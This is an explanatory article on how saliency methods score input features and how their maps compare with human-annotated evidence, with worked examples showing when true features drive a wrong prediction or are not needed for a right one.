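# Interpreting Saliency Methods: When the True Features of an Input Drive a Wrong Prediction or Are Not Needed for a Right One

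## What it means for true features to drive a prediction or to be unneeded

A saliency method scores how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers apply such methods mainly to neural networks, because it is hard to tell from the millions of numbers inside a network why it produced one output and not another. A common use is to compare the scores with the evidence a person would point to, such as the dog in a photograph of a dog. We would expect high scores on the dog when the model answers "dog", and high scores on the sofa when it wrongly answers "sofa". But the model can also answer wrongly when the true evidence has high scores, or answer correctly when that evidence seems to have played no part.

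### Classifiers, features and annotations

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. That label is its prediction, and most classifiers also give it a confidence between 0 and 1. The features of an input are its parts, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review.

A saliency map is the full set of scores for one input. For photographs, it is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* gives the example of a picture classified as a dog, where a highlighted head means that the pixels of the head mattered to that classification. One simple method scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Another, LIME, fits a small readable model that approximates the classifier around one input and takes the scores from that model. To compare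 a map with anything an annotator drew, an analyst first reduces it to a set of salient features, S, for example by keeping only the highest-scoring regions.

S is compared with the ground-truth features, G, which a person has annotated as the evidence for the correct label. Everything else in the input is context. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), which set up this comparison, took G from several datasets. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, G is the inside of a rectangle around the labelled object, so it includes a little background at the corners. In photographs of skin lesions, G is the area of the lesion. In reviews from the site BeerAdvocate, which rate a beer's aroma separately from its taste and appearance, G for aroma is the sentences about the smell.

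### Two expected outcomes and two surprising ones

A prediction is right or wrong, and the true features either matter to it or do not. That makes four combinations:

| | True features matter | True features do not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | A trailer truck, recognised from almost every pixel in its rectangle | A snowmobile, recognised from a helmet |
| **Prediction wrong** | A moped, called a "motor scooter" | A moped, called a "church" because of the church behind it |

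All four examples come from Boggust and colleagues, who ran ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs and took S from LIME.

The first surprising case is the moped in the lower left. S closely matches the rectangle around the vehicle, so nothing in the map suggests that the network relied on other parts of the image, but the prediction is wrong. Boggust and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous label, a known problem with ImageNet. "Wrong" here means only that the prediction differs from the dataset's label, and a person might well have given the network's answer.

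The network labels the snowmobile image correctly, but the pixels LIME highlights belong to a helmet. Helmets and snowmobiles tend to appear together, so the helmet is evidence for the label. Boggust and colleagues still judge that a model working this way would not be reliable in real-life use.

Interest in these two cells goes back to a remark in the same paper, which sorted predictions by the overlap of S and G and found eight recurring patterns. The paper describes the range of those patterns in two ways. In the introduction, they range from close agreement with human reasoning to wrong predictions based on context, which is the unsurprising diagonal of the table. In the discussion, they range along the other diagonal, from true features that are important to a wrong prediction to true features that are not important to a right one. Which cases belong on this second diagonal depends on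 what "important" means, and a LIME map only estimates importance. A more direct way to define importance is by what happens to the prediction when someone removes the features.

### Definitions by removal

An image classifier cannot accept a picture with a hole in it, so removing a feature means replacing its value with a stand-in, the masking baseline. This might be zero, the average value in the data, or a blurred version of the original. For any set of features A in an input:

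- A *drives* the prediction if removing or altering A changes it.
- A is *unneeded* if the prediction stays the same after A's removal.
- A is *sufficient* if the model gives the same prediction when everything except A is masked.

So the test for "unneeded" masks A, and the test for "sufficient" masks everything else. G is therefore unneeded exactly when the context is sufficient, because both tests mask G. In the snowmobile photograph, this means masking the machine and checking whether the network still predicts "snowmobile". For the moped, the true features drive the error if masking the vehicle changes the prediction from "motor scooter" to anything else, even another wrong answer.

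"Drive" is slightly broader than the opposite of "unneeded", because a feature can be altered without being removed. A network might still predict "snowmobile" when a grey patch covers the machine but change its prediction when a horse stands there instead. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) uses the broader sense, defining a feature as necessary for a prediction if changing it to some other value, with the rest of the input fixed, would change the prediction.

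Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, complained that work on explaining AI models applies the notions of necessity and sufficiency inconsistently, and the definitions published since still differ. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set of pixels necessary if masking it changes the label and masking any smaller part of it does not. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter test, in which removing the set must bring the output close to the average output the model gives when it has no information about the input. Under that test, a set whose removal changes the label may still not count as necessary.

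There is also the matter of what has to stay "the same". The definitions above look only at the label, and a label can survive while the confidence behind it collapses. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50 classifies with confidence 0.6. A very small set of its pixels is sufficient for the same label, but with confidence 0.04. Work on text often measures the change in confidence instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence, define the comprehensiveness of a set of words r as

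m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

where m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to its predicted label j on the full text x, and x \ r is the text without r. A large drop means that r influenced the prediction, so this is a graded form of "drive". Their measure of sufficiency asks whether r alone carries enough signal for the prediction.

Finally, a claim that some features are unneeded is always relative to the masking baseline, the values that replace the masked features. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) found that masking with zeros disturbed predictions more than masking with average values did, and took this as a reason to prefer the average.

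### Why sufficient features may not be needed

It is tempting to think that if the object is enough for the prediction, the prediction must depend on the object. A function of two features shows that it need not. Let x1 stand for the object and x2 for the background, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if masked, and let the output be

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

An output of 1 means that the model gives the label.

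| Object, x1 | Background, x2 | Output, f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the original input. The output is still 1 when only the background is masked, so the object is sufficient. It is also 1 when only the object is masked, so the background is sufficient too, and neither is needed. The output changes only when both are masked, so the pair drives the prediction although neither does alone.

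*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network that behaves this way to illustrate how methods that perturb one input at a time can underrate features whose contribution has already reached its maximum. Saliency methods divide the credit between x1 and x2 differently, so their maps of this function can disagree.

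If the function is instead min(x1, x2), the output is 1 only if both features are present, so each drives the prediction and neither is sufficient alone. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* gives the general rule that a feature is necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. For min(1, x1 + x2), the object alone is one sufficient set and the background alone is another. No feature belongs to both sets, so neither feature is necessary.

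Real models behave like the first function. Carter and colleagues search an input for a minimal sufficient set of features, mask it, and repeat the search on what remains until the remainder no longer yields the same decision. In one beer review they found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for a positive aroma prediction. Since the search continued after the first group was masked, the prediction must have stayed the same without that group, so the group was sufficient but not needed. Masking all three groups together changes the decision.

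This limits the four-way table. If the network still answers "snowmobile" with the machine masked, the machine is unneeded, but the network doesn't necessarily ignore it, because the machine might also be sufficient for that answer. Telling these two cases apart requires the second test, with only the machine left visible.

Sufficiency in this sense is also weaker than the word suggests, because it concerns only one altered input. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" when everything else is masked. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, even though ResNet50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug". In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call the sense used here deletion sufficiency, meaning that the prediction stays the same when the rest of the input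 is removed. Full sufficiency requires every input containing the selected part to get the same label. For example, the word "great" may be deletion-sufficient for a model to call one review positive, but it is not fully sufficient if the model calls a review containing "not great" negative. Deletion sufficiency is always achievable, because one can select the entire input, and Weinbauer and colleagues identify tasks where it conveys nothing about the classifier.

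### Highlighting, using, and using as a person would

When S covers G closely, a reader can easily slide between three different claims:

1. The saliency map highlights the true features.
2. The model uses the true features.
3. The model uses the true features as a person would.

Comparing S with G supports only a claim about what the map highlights. Inferring what the model uses also requires the map to be accurate, a property usually called faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both definitions.

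An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They worry more about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

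DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement with human annotations shows that an explanation is plausible, but not whether the model relied on the words people marked. The overlap of S and G by itself also measures plausibility. It is evidence about the model only to the extent that the saliency method is faithful. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that they use saliency as a proxy for the model's reasoning, and that their method can inherit the faults of saliency methods.

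Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human annotations can't be used to identify faithful saliency methods, because an explanation has to work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and human labels bring in expectations about what the model *should* do. In the snowmobile example, if the network relied on the helmet, a faithful map must highlight the helmet, and grading maps by their overlap with G would lower that map's score even though it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which may vary from one region of the input space to another. A method that is faithful on correctly classified photographs may therefore be less faithful on misclassified ones.

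Even if the map is faithful and the model uses G, the model may not use G as a person would. Across three networks and several datasets, the sufficient sets that Kelly and Chockler found with their tool ReX averaged about 4% of the image. A patch that small can lie entirely on the object and still have little to do with how people recognise it.

The annotation is an imperfect record of human reasoning too. *ERASER* treats the passages people mark as sufficient for a judgement, though not always as all the evidence there is. But what is enough for a person may not be enough for a model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers were using human-marked evidence as the gold standard before anyone had established whether it scores well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. With images, Boggust and colleagues note that people may need less than the rectangle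 contains, since a dog's face is enough to identify a dog. People may also need more. A round black object is hard to recognise as a hockey puck without a player or a rink in view, so a model that needs the rink to name the puck is relying on context just as a person would.

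## How saliency methods score input features

Every comparison of S with G starts from a saliency map, and the meaning of a high score in that map depends on the method used. Two methods can produce very different maps of the same photograph without either being wrong, because they compute different quantities. We can show this by hand with the function f = min(1, x1 + x2), where the object x1 and the background x2 are each enough for the label.

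The input is (1, 1), with both features present. Many methods also need a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of the features, here (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. For a real classifier, f(x) is the network's score for one class.

### Gradients

The plain gradient scores feature i by

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes slightly. Analysts often take the absolute value. The method needs access to the network's gradients, and one backward pass through the network gives the scores of all pixels at once. The maps tend to be speckled, with many scattered pixels standing out.

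Both gradients are 0 in the worked function. The sum x1 + x2 is 2, and f stays at 1 until the sum falls below 1, so a slight change to either feature leaves the output unchanged. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable version of this function to argue that plain gradients fail a basic requirement. The requirement is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score.

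The output of a real network often flattens gradually instead of at a sharp corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of saliency methods, gives the example 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, a common variant called gradient × input, does not solve this problem.

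SmoothGrad reduces the speckle. It adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

average over ε of |∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ|

The analyst chooses the noise level σ, the standard deviation of ε. In the worked function the gradient is 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, so the SmoothGrad score is the probability that the noise pushes the sum below 1. This probability is about 0.08 for each feature at σ = 0.5 and practically 0 at σ = 0.1. Some versions average the signed gradients, which gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model.

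Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through such a unit only if both the unit's input and the incoming gradient are positive. The resulting maps have sharp outlines.

However, the scores depend on how someone happened to build the network. For inputs that are not negative, the worked function equals both of these:

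1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

In the first version, the unit is off at (1, 1), so guided backpropagation gives both features a score of 0. In the second version, both units are on, but the method blocks the negative gradient at the second unit, so each feature gets a score of 1. The plain gradient is 0 in both versions. Guided backpropagation also does badly in tests that randomise a network's weights.

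### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gets around the flat region by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a photograph with a black baseline, α = 0 is the black image, α = 1 is the photograph, and the values in between are darkened copies. The program computes the gradient at a series of these copies, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the pixel's value minus its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

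On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α and their sum is 2α. Each gradient is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 after that, so each feature's integral and score are 0.5. The corner at one half is a single point, so it does not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the scores for networks with ReLU and max functions match those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

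The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any path between the two points, but how the total is divided between the features depends on the path. A path that brings in the object first, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), gives the whole score to the object, while one that brings in the background first gives it to the background. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is simple and treats interchangeable features alike. Later papers found counterexamples to their claims that the method is unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave four sets of axioms that single it out within a class of methods.

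The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0, whatever its role in the prediction. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh et al., 2023) gives the example of an X-ray in which black pixels indicate a fracture. With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients marks those pixels as unimportant. Sundararajan and colleagues propose the black image as a natural baseline for object recognition, but Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one.

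The choice of baseline can also bring the method closer to testing whether features are needed. Suppose the baseline masks only the object, so that x′ is (0, 1). The output is 1 at both ends of the path, and both scores are 0. In general, if the baseline masks only the true features G, the scores within G add up to exactly the drop in output that masking G causes. If the baseline masks the whole input, the scores add up to the effect of masking everything, and that total doesn't measure the effect of masking G alone.

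DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and propagates the differences back through the network in a single pass. It also gives each feature 0.5 here. XRAI, another related method, divides an image into regions, sums the integrated gradients in each region and divides by the region's area, so its maps show whole patches instead of single pixels.

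### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and combines them for a class c:

αₖ = average over positions of ∂f_c/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ estimates how much a stronger response of filter k would raise the score for the class. The final ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only the positions that support the class. Grad-CAM does not apply to the function in the worked example, because that function has no convolutional layer.

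Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap. For a standard photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last feature maps of ResNet50 are 7 × 7 grids, and the program stretches the result back to the size of the photograph. Each cell then covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the highlighted area will extend past the edges of a small object even if the network used nothing outside it. Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong places because it averages the gradients before multiplying them by the feature maps. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying position by position.

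### Masking parts of the input

Other methods treat the model as a black box: they feed it altered inputs and read off the outputs. The simplest is occlusion, which replaces a patch p of the input with a stand-in value and records the change:

score of p = f(x) − f(x with p masked)

Occlusion gives 0 to both features of the worked function, because either one can disappear without any effect.

RISE uses many random masks instead of hiding one patch at a time. A pixel's score is, in effect, the average output over the masks that leave it visible. In the worked function, the output is 1 whenever the object or the background is visible, so both score 1. If each feature is visible half the time, a third feature that the function ignores would still score 0.75, the average output over all masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same map.

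LIME also uses random masks but fits a model to the results. For a photograph the procedure is:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels masked, and run the classifier on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible. Its coefficients are the scores.

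In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(x masked by z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z lists which superpixels are visible, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For the ImageNet photographs in *Shared Interest*, Boggust and colleagues ran 1,000 masked copies per image and kept the five superpixels with the strongest support for the prediction as S. The size of S then depends partly on how the program divided up the image.

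If all four masks of the worked function get equal weight, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5z1 + 0.5z2, and each feature scores 0.5. But LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the original gets a weight of 1, each copy with one feature masked gets 0.5, and the copy with both masked gets 0.1, each score drops to 0.2. As the weight of the fully masked copy shrinks to 0, the scores do too, because the output is 1 on the other three copies. LIME can therefore give each feature a score anywhere from 0 to 0.5 for the same model, depending on how the analyst defines similarity.

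### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(A) be the output when only the features in A are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

where the sum runs over all sets A that leave out i. The bracket is what the feature adds to the features already present. The weights amount to bringing in the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what i adds.

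The two features can be added in two orders. In each order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the object and the background each average 0.5, the same as for integrated gradients. The two methods can also give different results. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller value, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues point this out and call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

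Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features and far too many for an image. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate these values. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to masked copies of the input, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values exactly if every mask were included. In practice, it samples a small share of the masks.

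Gradient SHAP is a hybrid with integrated gradients. It draws baselines x′ at random from the data, picks a random point on the path from each baseline to the input, and averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over these draws. If half the baselines in the worked example were (0, 0) and the other half (0, 1), each feature would score 0.25, midway between the two results of integrated gradients.

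This leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to replace it with baseline values regardless of what else is in the image. Another is to average the output over real inputs that share the features still present. The two can give very different scores when features tend to occur together. Suppose a network looks only at the snowmobile and ignores helmets, and that half of all photographs contain both and the other half neither. For a photograph with both, the first option, with baseline values drawn from the data, gives the snowmobile 0.5 and the helmet 0. The second gives them 0.25 each, because the helmet gets credit for always appearing with a snowmobile, which the network does use. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which option is better, and they ask anyone who publishes Shapley values to name the one they used.

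### Sufficient input subsets

Sufficient input subsets, or SIS, returns sets of features instead of scores. It is the method by which Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words in one beer review. The analyst sets a threshold τ that the output must reach for the decision to count as the same. The search then goes backwards from the full input:

1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat with the remaining features until none is visible.
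2. Start again from the fully masked input and restore the features in reverse order, the last one masked coming back first, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and search the rest in the same way. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach τ.

In the worked function, masking either feature first leaves the output at 1, so the two tie. If the program masks the object first, it masks the background last and restores it first. Restoring the background alone brings the output to 1, so the first subset contains only the background. Continuing the search yields a second subset containing only the object.

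Carter and colleagues keep masking features until none are left, even after the output falls below τ, because the output may recover as more features are masked. Their procedure guarantees that dropping any single feature from a subset it returns will push the output below τ, but the subset may not be the smallest sufficient one in the image. The procedure returns nothing if the fully masked input already gets the same decision, since no part of the input is then responsible.

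The procedure is slow because each masking step tries every remaining feature. One backward pass over the 50,176 pixels of a standard photograph takes more than a billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues could try all the candidates for a step in parallel, but the number of steps still grows with the number of features.

### What the scores reveal about sufficiency and need

The opposite of the worked function is x1 × x2. Like min(x1, x2), it equals 1 only if both features are present, so each is needed and neither is sufficient.

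| Method | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SIS | {x1} and {x2}, as separate subsets | {x1, x2}, as one subset |

Three of the six methods give identical scores to min(1, x1 + x2) and x1 × x2, although the two functions behave in opposite ways when one feature is removed. With two features, the Shapley value averages what a feature adds alone, which tests sufficiency, and what it adds when the other is already present, which tests need. These amounts are 1 and 0 for min(1, x1 + x2) and 0 and 1 for x1 × x2, so each feature scores 0.5 in both functions. The linear fits to the two functions differ only in the constant term, 0.25 for the first and −0.25 for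 the second, which a saliency map does not show.

So a high score for the moped in a SHAP map does not mean that masking the moped would change the prediction. A score of 0 from integrated gradients also does not mean that a feature is unneeded. For example, integrated gradients gives x2 a score of 0 in min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), but masking x2 changes the output from 1 to 0.

Occlusion directly tests whether each patch of the input is needed for the prediction by covering one patch at a time. Plain gradients happen to agree with occlusion in the table, but they only measure the effect of very small changes to the input, so a feature can have a gradient of 0 and still be needed. For example, min(1, x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

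SIS tests sufficiency. *Saliency Cards* describes the SIS output as the minimum set of pixels "necessary" for the model to confidently give the same output. That wording is easy to misread, because the prediction may stay the same when any one subset is removed. The full collection of subsets does give some information about need. If the search finds a second subset, the first was not needed, as in the beer review. If it finds only one, masking that subset changes the decision, so the subset is both sufficient and a driver of the prediction.

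Some of the disagreement between methods disappears when a model is nearly linear. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) studied all methods that satisfy completeness, give 0 to features the model ignores, and score a sum of models by adding the scores for each model. They proved that the scores of any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is 0 for a linear model. For other models, its size is limited by the model's curvature, provided that small changes to the model cause only small changes to the scores. This limit is useless at a sharp corner like the one in min(1, x1 + x2), where the gradient gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 0.5.

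With real models the methods disagree a lot. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They argue that such a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path, and a definition of absence. That seems right, because every entry in the table is correct. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues find no consensus even on what saliency maps are for.

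### Which class a map explains

ResNet50 computes a separate score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a saliency map normally explains one of these scores. The predicted class is the obvious choice when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, a map could also explain the correct class, and the maps for the two classes can look completely different.

Take the moped in front of a church, and suppose a network with only two classes computes

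score for "church" = 3 × background

score for "moped" = 2 × vehicle

With both features equal to 1, the network predicts "church" over "moped" by 3 to 2. A map for "church" highlights only the background, and a map for "moped" highlights only the vehicle. The vehicle was the only evidence against the wrong prediction, but an analyst who used the map for the true class, "moped", would find that S closely matches G and might conclude that the vehicle caused the error.

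A map meant to show what led to an error should therefore explain the predicted class. Boggust and colleagues do this with LIME in *Shared Interest*, where S contains the superpixels that support the model's prediction. When the network calls a moped a "motor scooter", S is its evidence for "motor scooter". A map for the true class can still show whether the network picked up any evidence for the right answer.

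The sign of a saliency score also matters. Networks usually convert class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so evidence for one class lowers the probability of the others. In the example, the gradient of the probability of "church" is positive for the background and negative for the vehicle, in the ratio 3 to −2. Taking absolute values makes the vehicle look two-thirds as important to "church" as the church in the background, although masking the vehicle would make the network more confident in its wrong prediction. Keeping only the features with positive scores avoids this problem.

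### Cost, randomness and settings

*Saliency Cards* proposes a standard information sheet for each method, covering ten attributes. Five describe how the method works, three describe how it responds to changes in the input, the class or the model, and two concern how people read the map. The table draws on that paper's comparison of methods. The times in the table are orders of magnitude for one photograph on ResNet50 with one graphics processor.

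| Method | Needs from the model | Same map every time? | Time | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | Yes | 0.01 s | None |
| SmoothGrad | Depends on the method it smooths | No | About 20 times the method it smooths | Noise level, number of samples |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients | Yes | 0.01 s | None with plain gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Yes, with a fixed baseline | 0.1 s | Baseline, number of steps |
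| Grad-CAM | Gradients and a convolutional layer | Yes | 0.01 s | Choice of layer |
| RISE | Outputs only | No | 0.1 s | Masking value, type of masks |
| LIME | Outputs only | No | 10 s | Masks, linear model |
| Gradient SHAP | Gradients | No | 0.1 s | Source of baselines |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | No | 10 s | Masking value, linear model |
| SIS | Outputs only | Yes | Prohibitively slow | Masking value, threshold |

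A faster version of SIS, which uses gradients to mask features in batches, takes about 10 seconds per photograph. At that speed, computing maps for 50,000 photographs would take almost six days on one processor, compared with less than ten minutes for a method that takes 0.01 seconds per photograph.

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues also interviewed nine people. The eight who had used saliency methods all chose theirs at least partly because it was popular in earlier work. The interviewees disagreed about what a good method should do. The ninth, a radiologist, wanted the same map on every run because small areas of a scan can determine a diagnosis. A developer of saliency methods saw an advantage in maps that vary between runs, since they might reveal several sets of features that are each enough for the prediction. By that reasoning, a single map from LIME could easily miss one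 of these sets.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, divide the input into tokens, such as pieces of words or small patches of an image. Each layer mixes information between tokens according to a grid of attention weights. Used alone as saliency scores, these weights are weak evidence of what the model relied on, because very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

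Sarpong and Commey name two methods as standard for transformers in their 2026 survey. Attention rollout combines the weights of all L layers by multiplying the grids together:

Ã = Π (Aˡ + I)/2, for layers l = 1 to L

Here Aˡ is the attention grid of layer l, and the identity matrix I accounts for the information each token carries forward unchanged. The formula contains no class score, so rollout produces the same map for "moped" as for "church" and cannot separate evidence for a wrong prediction from evidence for the right one.

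The other is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the class score and hands it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. In its basic form the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the unit's activation times its weight in the sum that feeds unit j, and k runs over all the units that feed j. The transformer version extends this to the attention layers. Because it starts from a class score, an analyst can run it once for the predicted class and once for the true one.

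For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey also list DeepLIFT, LIME, and integrated gradients with a neutral token as the baseline. Methods that need only the model's outputs, such as Kernel SHAP and occlusion, work on a transformer without changes. The survey's literature search covered almost entirely work published by the end of 2024, so its list may leave out newer methods.

Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, because gradients take a lot of computation at that scale and the same prompt can lead to different answers. It is also unclear whether the feature to score should be a token, a phrase or a whole document.

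## Measuring the overlap between salient and true features

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and it is easy to remember mostly the striking ones. *Shared Interest* gives each input three scores between 0 and 1 that measure the overlap between the salient features S and the annotated features G, so an analyst can sort thousands of predictions by score. But the scores also depend on how someone drew G and how the analyst selected S from the saliency map.

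### What the annotation marks

Annotating an object with a rectangle is quick but inexact. A ball that touches all four sides of a square box fills π/4, or 79%, of it, so a saliency map that matched the ball perfectly would still miss 21% of G. A ski lying diagonally would leave most of its box empty. A segmentation, which traces the object's outline, avoids this problem, but relevant evidence can lie outside the outline. A dermatologist who reviewed melanoma predictions with Boggust and colleagues pointed out that cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented edge of a lesion, so a model that relied on the surrounding skin might have been using real evidence.

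Some researchers widen G to allow for this. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) extends the outlines of brain regions by 2 mm because the boundary carries information. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) adds a 15-pixel margin, but does so to make the comparison fairer to methods with coarse maps.

Annotators marked whole sentences in the beer reviews, so G for aroma includes words like "the" and "is" that don't describe the smell. In one review the salient words were "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla", which cover little of G but might be all a person needs to judge the aroma. A developer of SIS who explored the reviews with Boggust and colleagues also found incomplete and incorrect annotations that the original analysis had missed. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in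 Text Classification* (2024) lists the annotators' biases, guidelines and expertise as further sources of inconsistency. Legal scholars might have marked different passages in its texts on forced labour.

All these annotations mark the labelled thing, but a person may need to see less than that to recognise it, as with the dog's face, or more, as with the hockey rink. The alternative is to ask people which parts matter. Morrison, Mehra and Perer do this in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, using 100 ImageNet photographs with masks that combine user-study participants' responses.

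### From a map to a set

For every method except SIS, the analyst has to choose a threshold to get S from the map. Boggust and colleagues use two kinds of threshold.

A score-based threshold uses only the saliency map. It might keep every feature that scores more than one standard deviation above the mean, the top 5% of features, or as many features as G contains. A model-based threshold also uses the model. The program adds features from highest score to lowest until the model makes its original prediction from those features alone with enough confidence, which was 85% for the beer reviews.

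A model-based set of salient features S is sufficient for the prediction by construction, but a score-based S might not be, because even a map of pure noise has a top 5% of scores.

### The three coverage measures

Writing |A| for the number of features in a set A, the three scores are:

- ground-truth coverage (GTC) = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|
- intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

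Here G ∩ S contains the features in both sets, and G ∪ S contains the features in at least one. If we treat the map as a detector of true features, ground-truth coverage is its recall, the share of true features it detects. Saliency coverage is its precision, the share of detected features that are true. IoU is also known as the Jaccard index, a standard measure of the similarity of two sets.

Any two of the scores determine the third. Adding the sizes of G and S counts the overlap twice, so

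|G ∪ S| = |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|

and dividing by |G ∩ S|, if it is not zero, gives

1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1

IoU is therefore never higher than the lower of the two coverages. It also cannot distinguish a map that is too small from one that is too large. For example, IoU is 0.5 both when S is exactly half of the object and when S is the whole object plus an equal area of background. The two coverages are 0.5 and 1 in the first case but 1 and 0.5 in the second, and several of the eight patterns that Boggust and colleagues describe depend on that difference.

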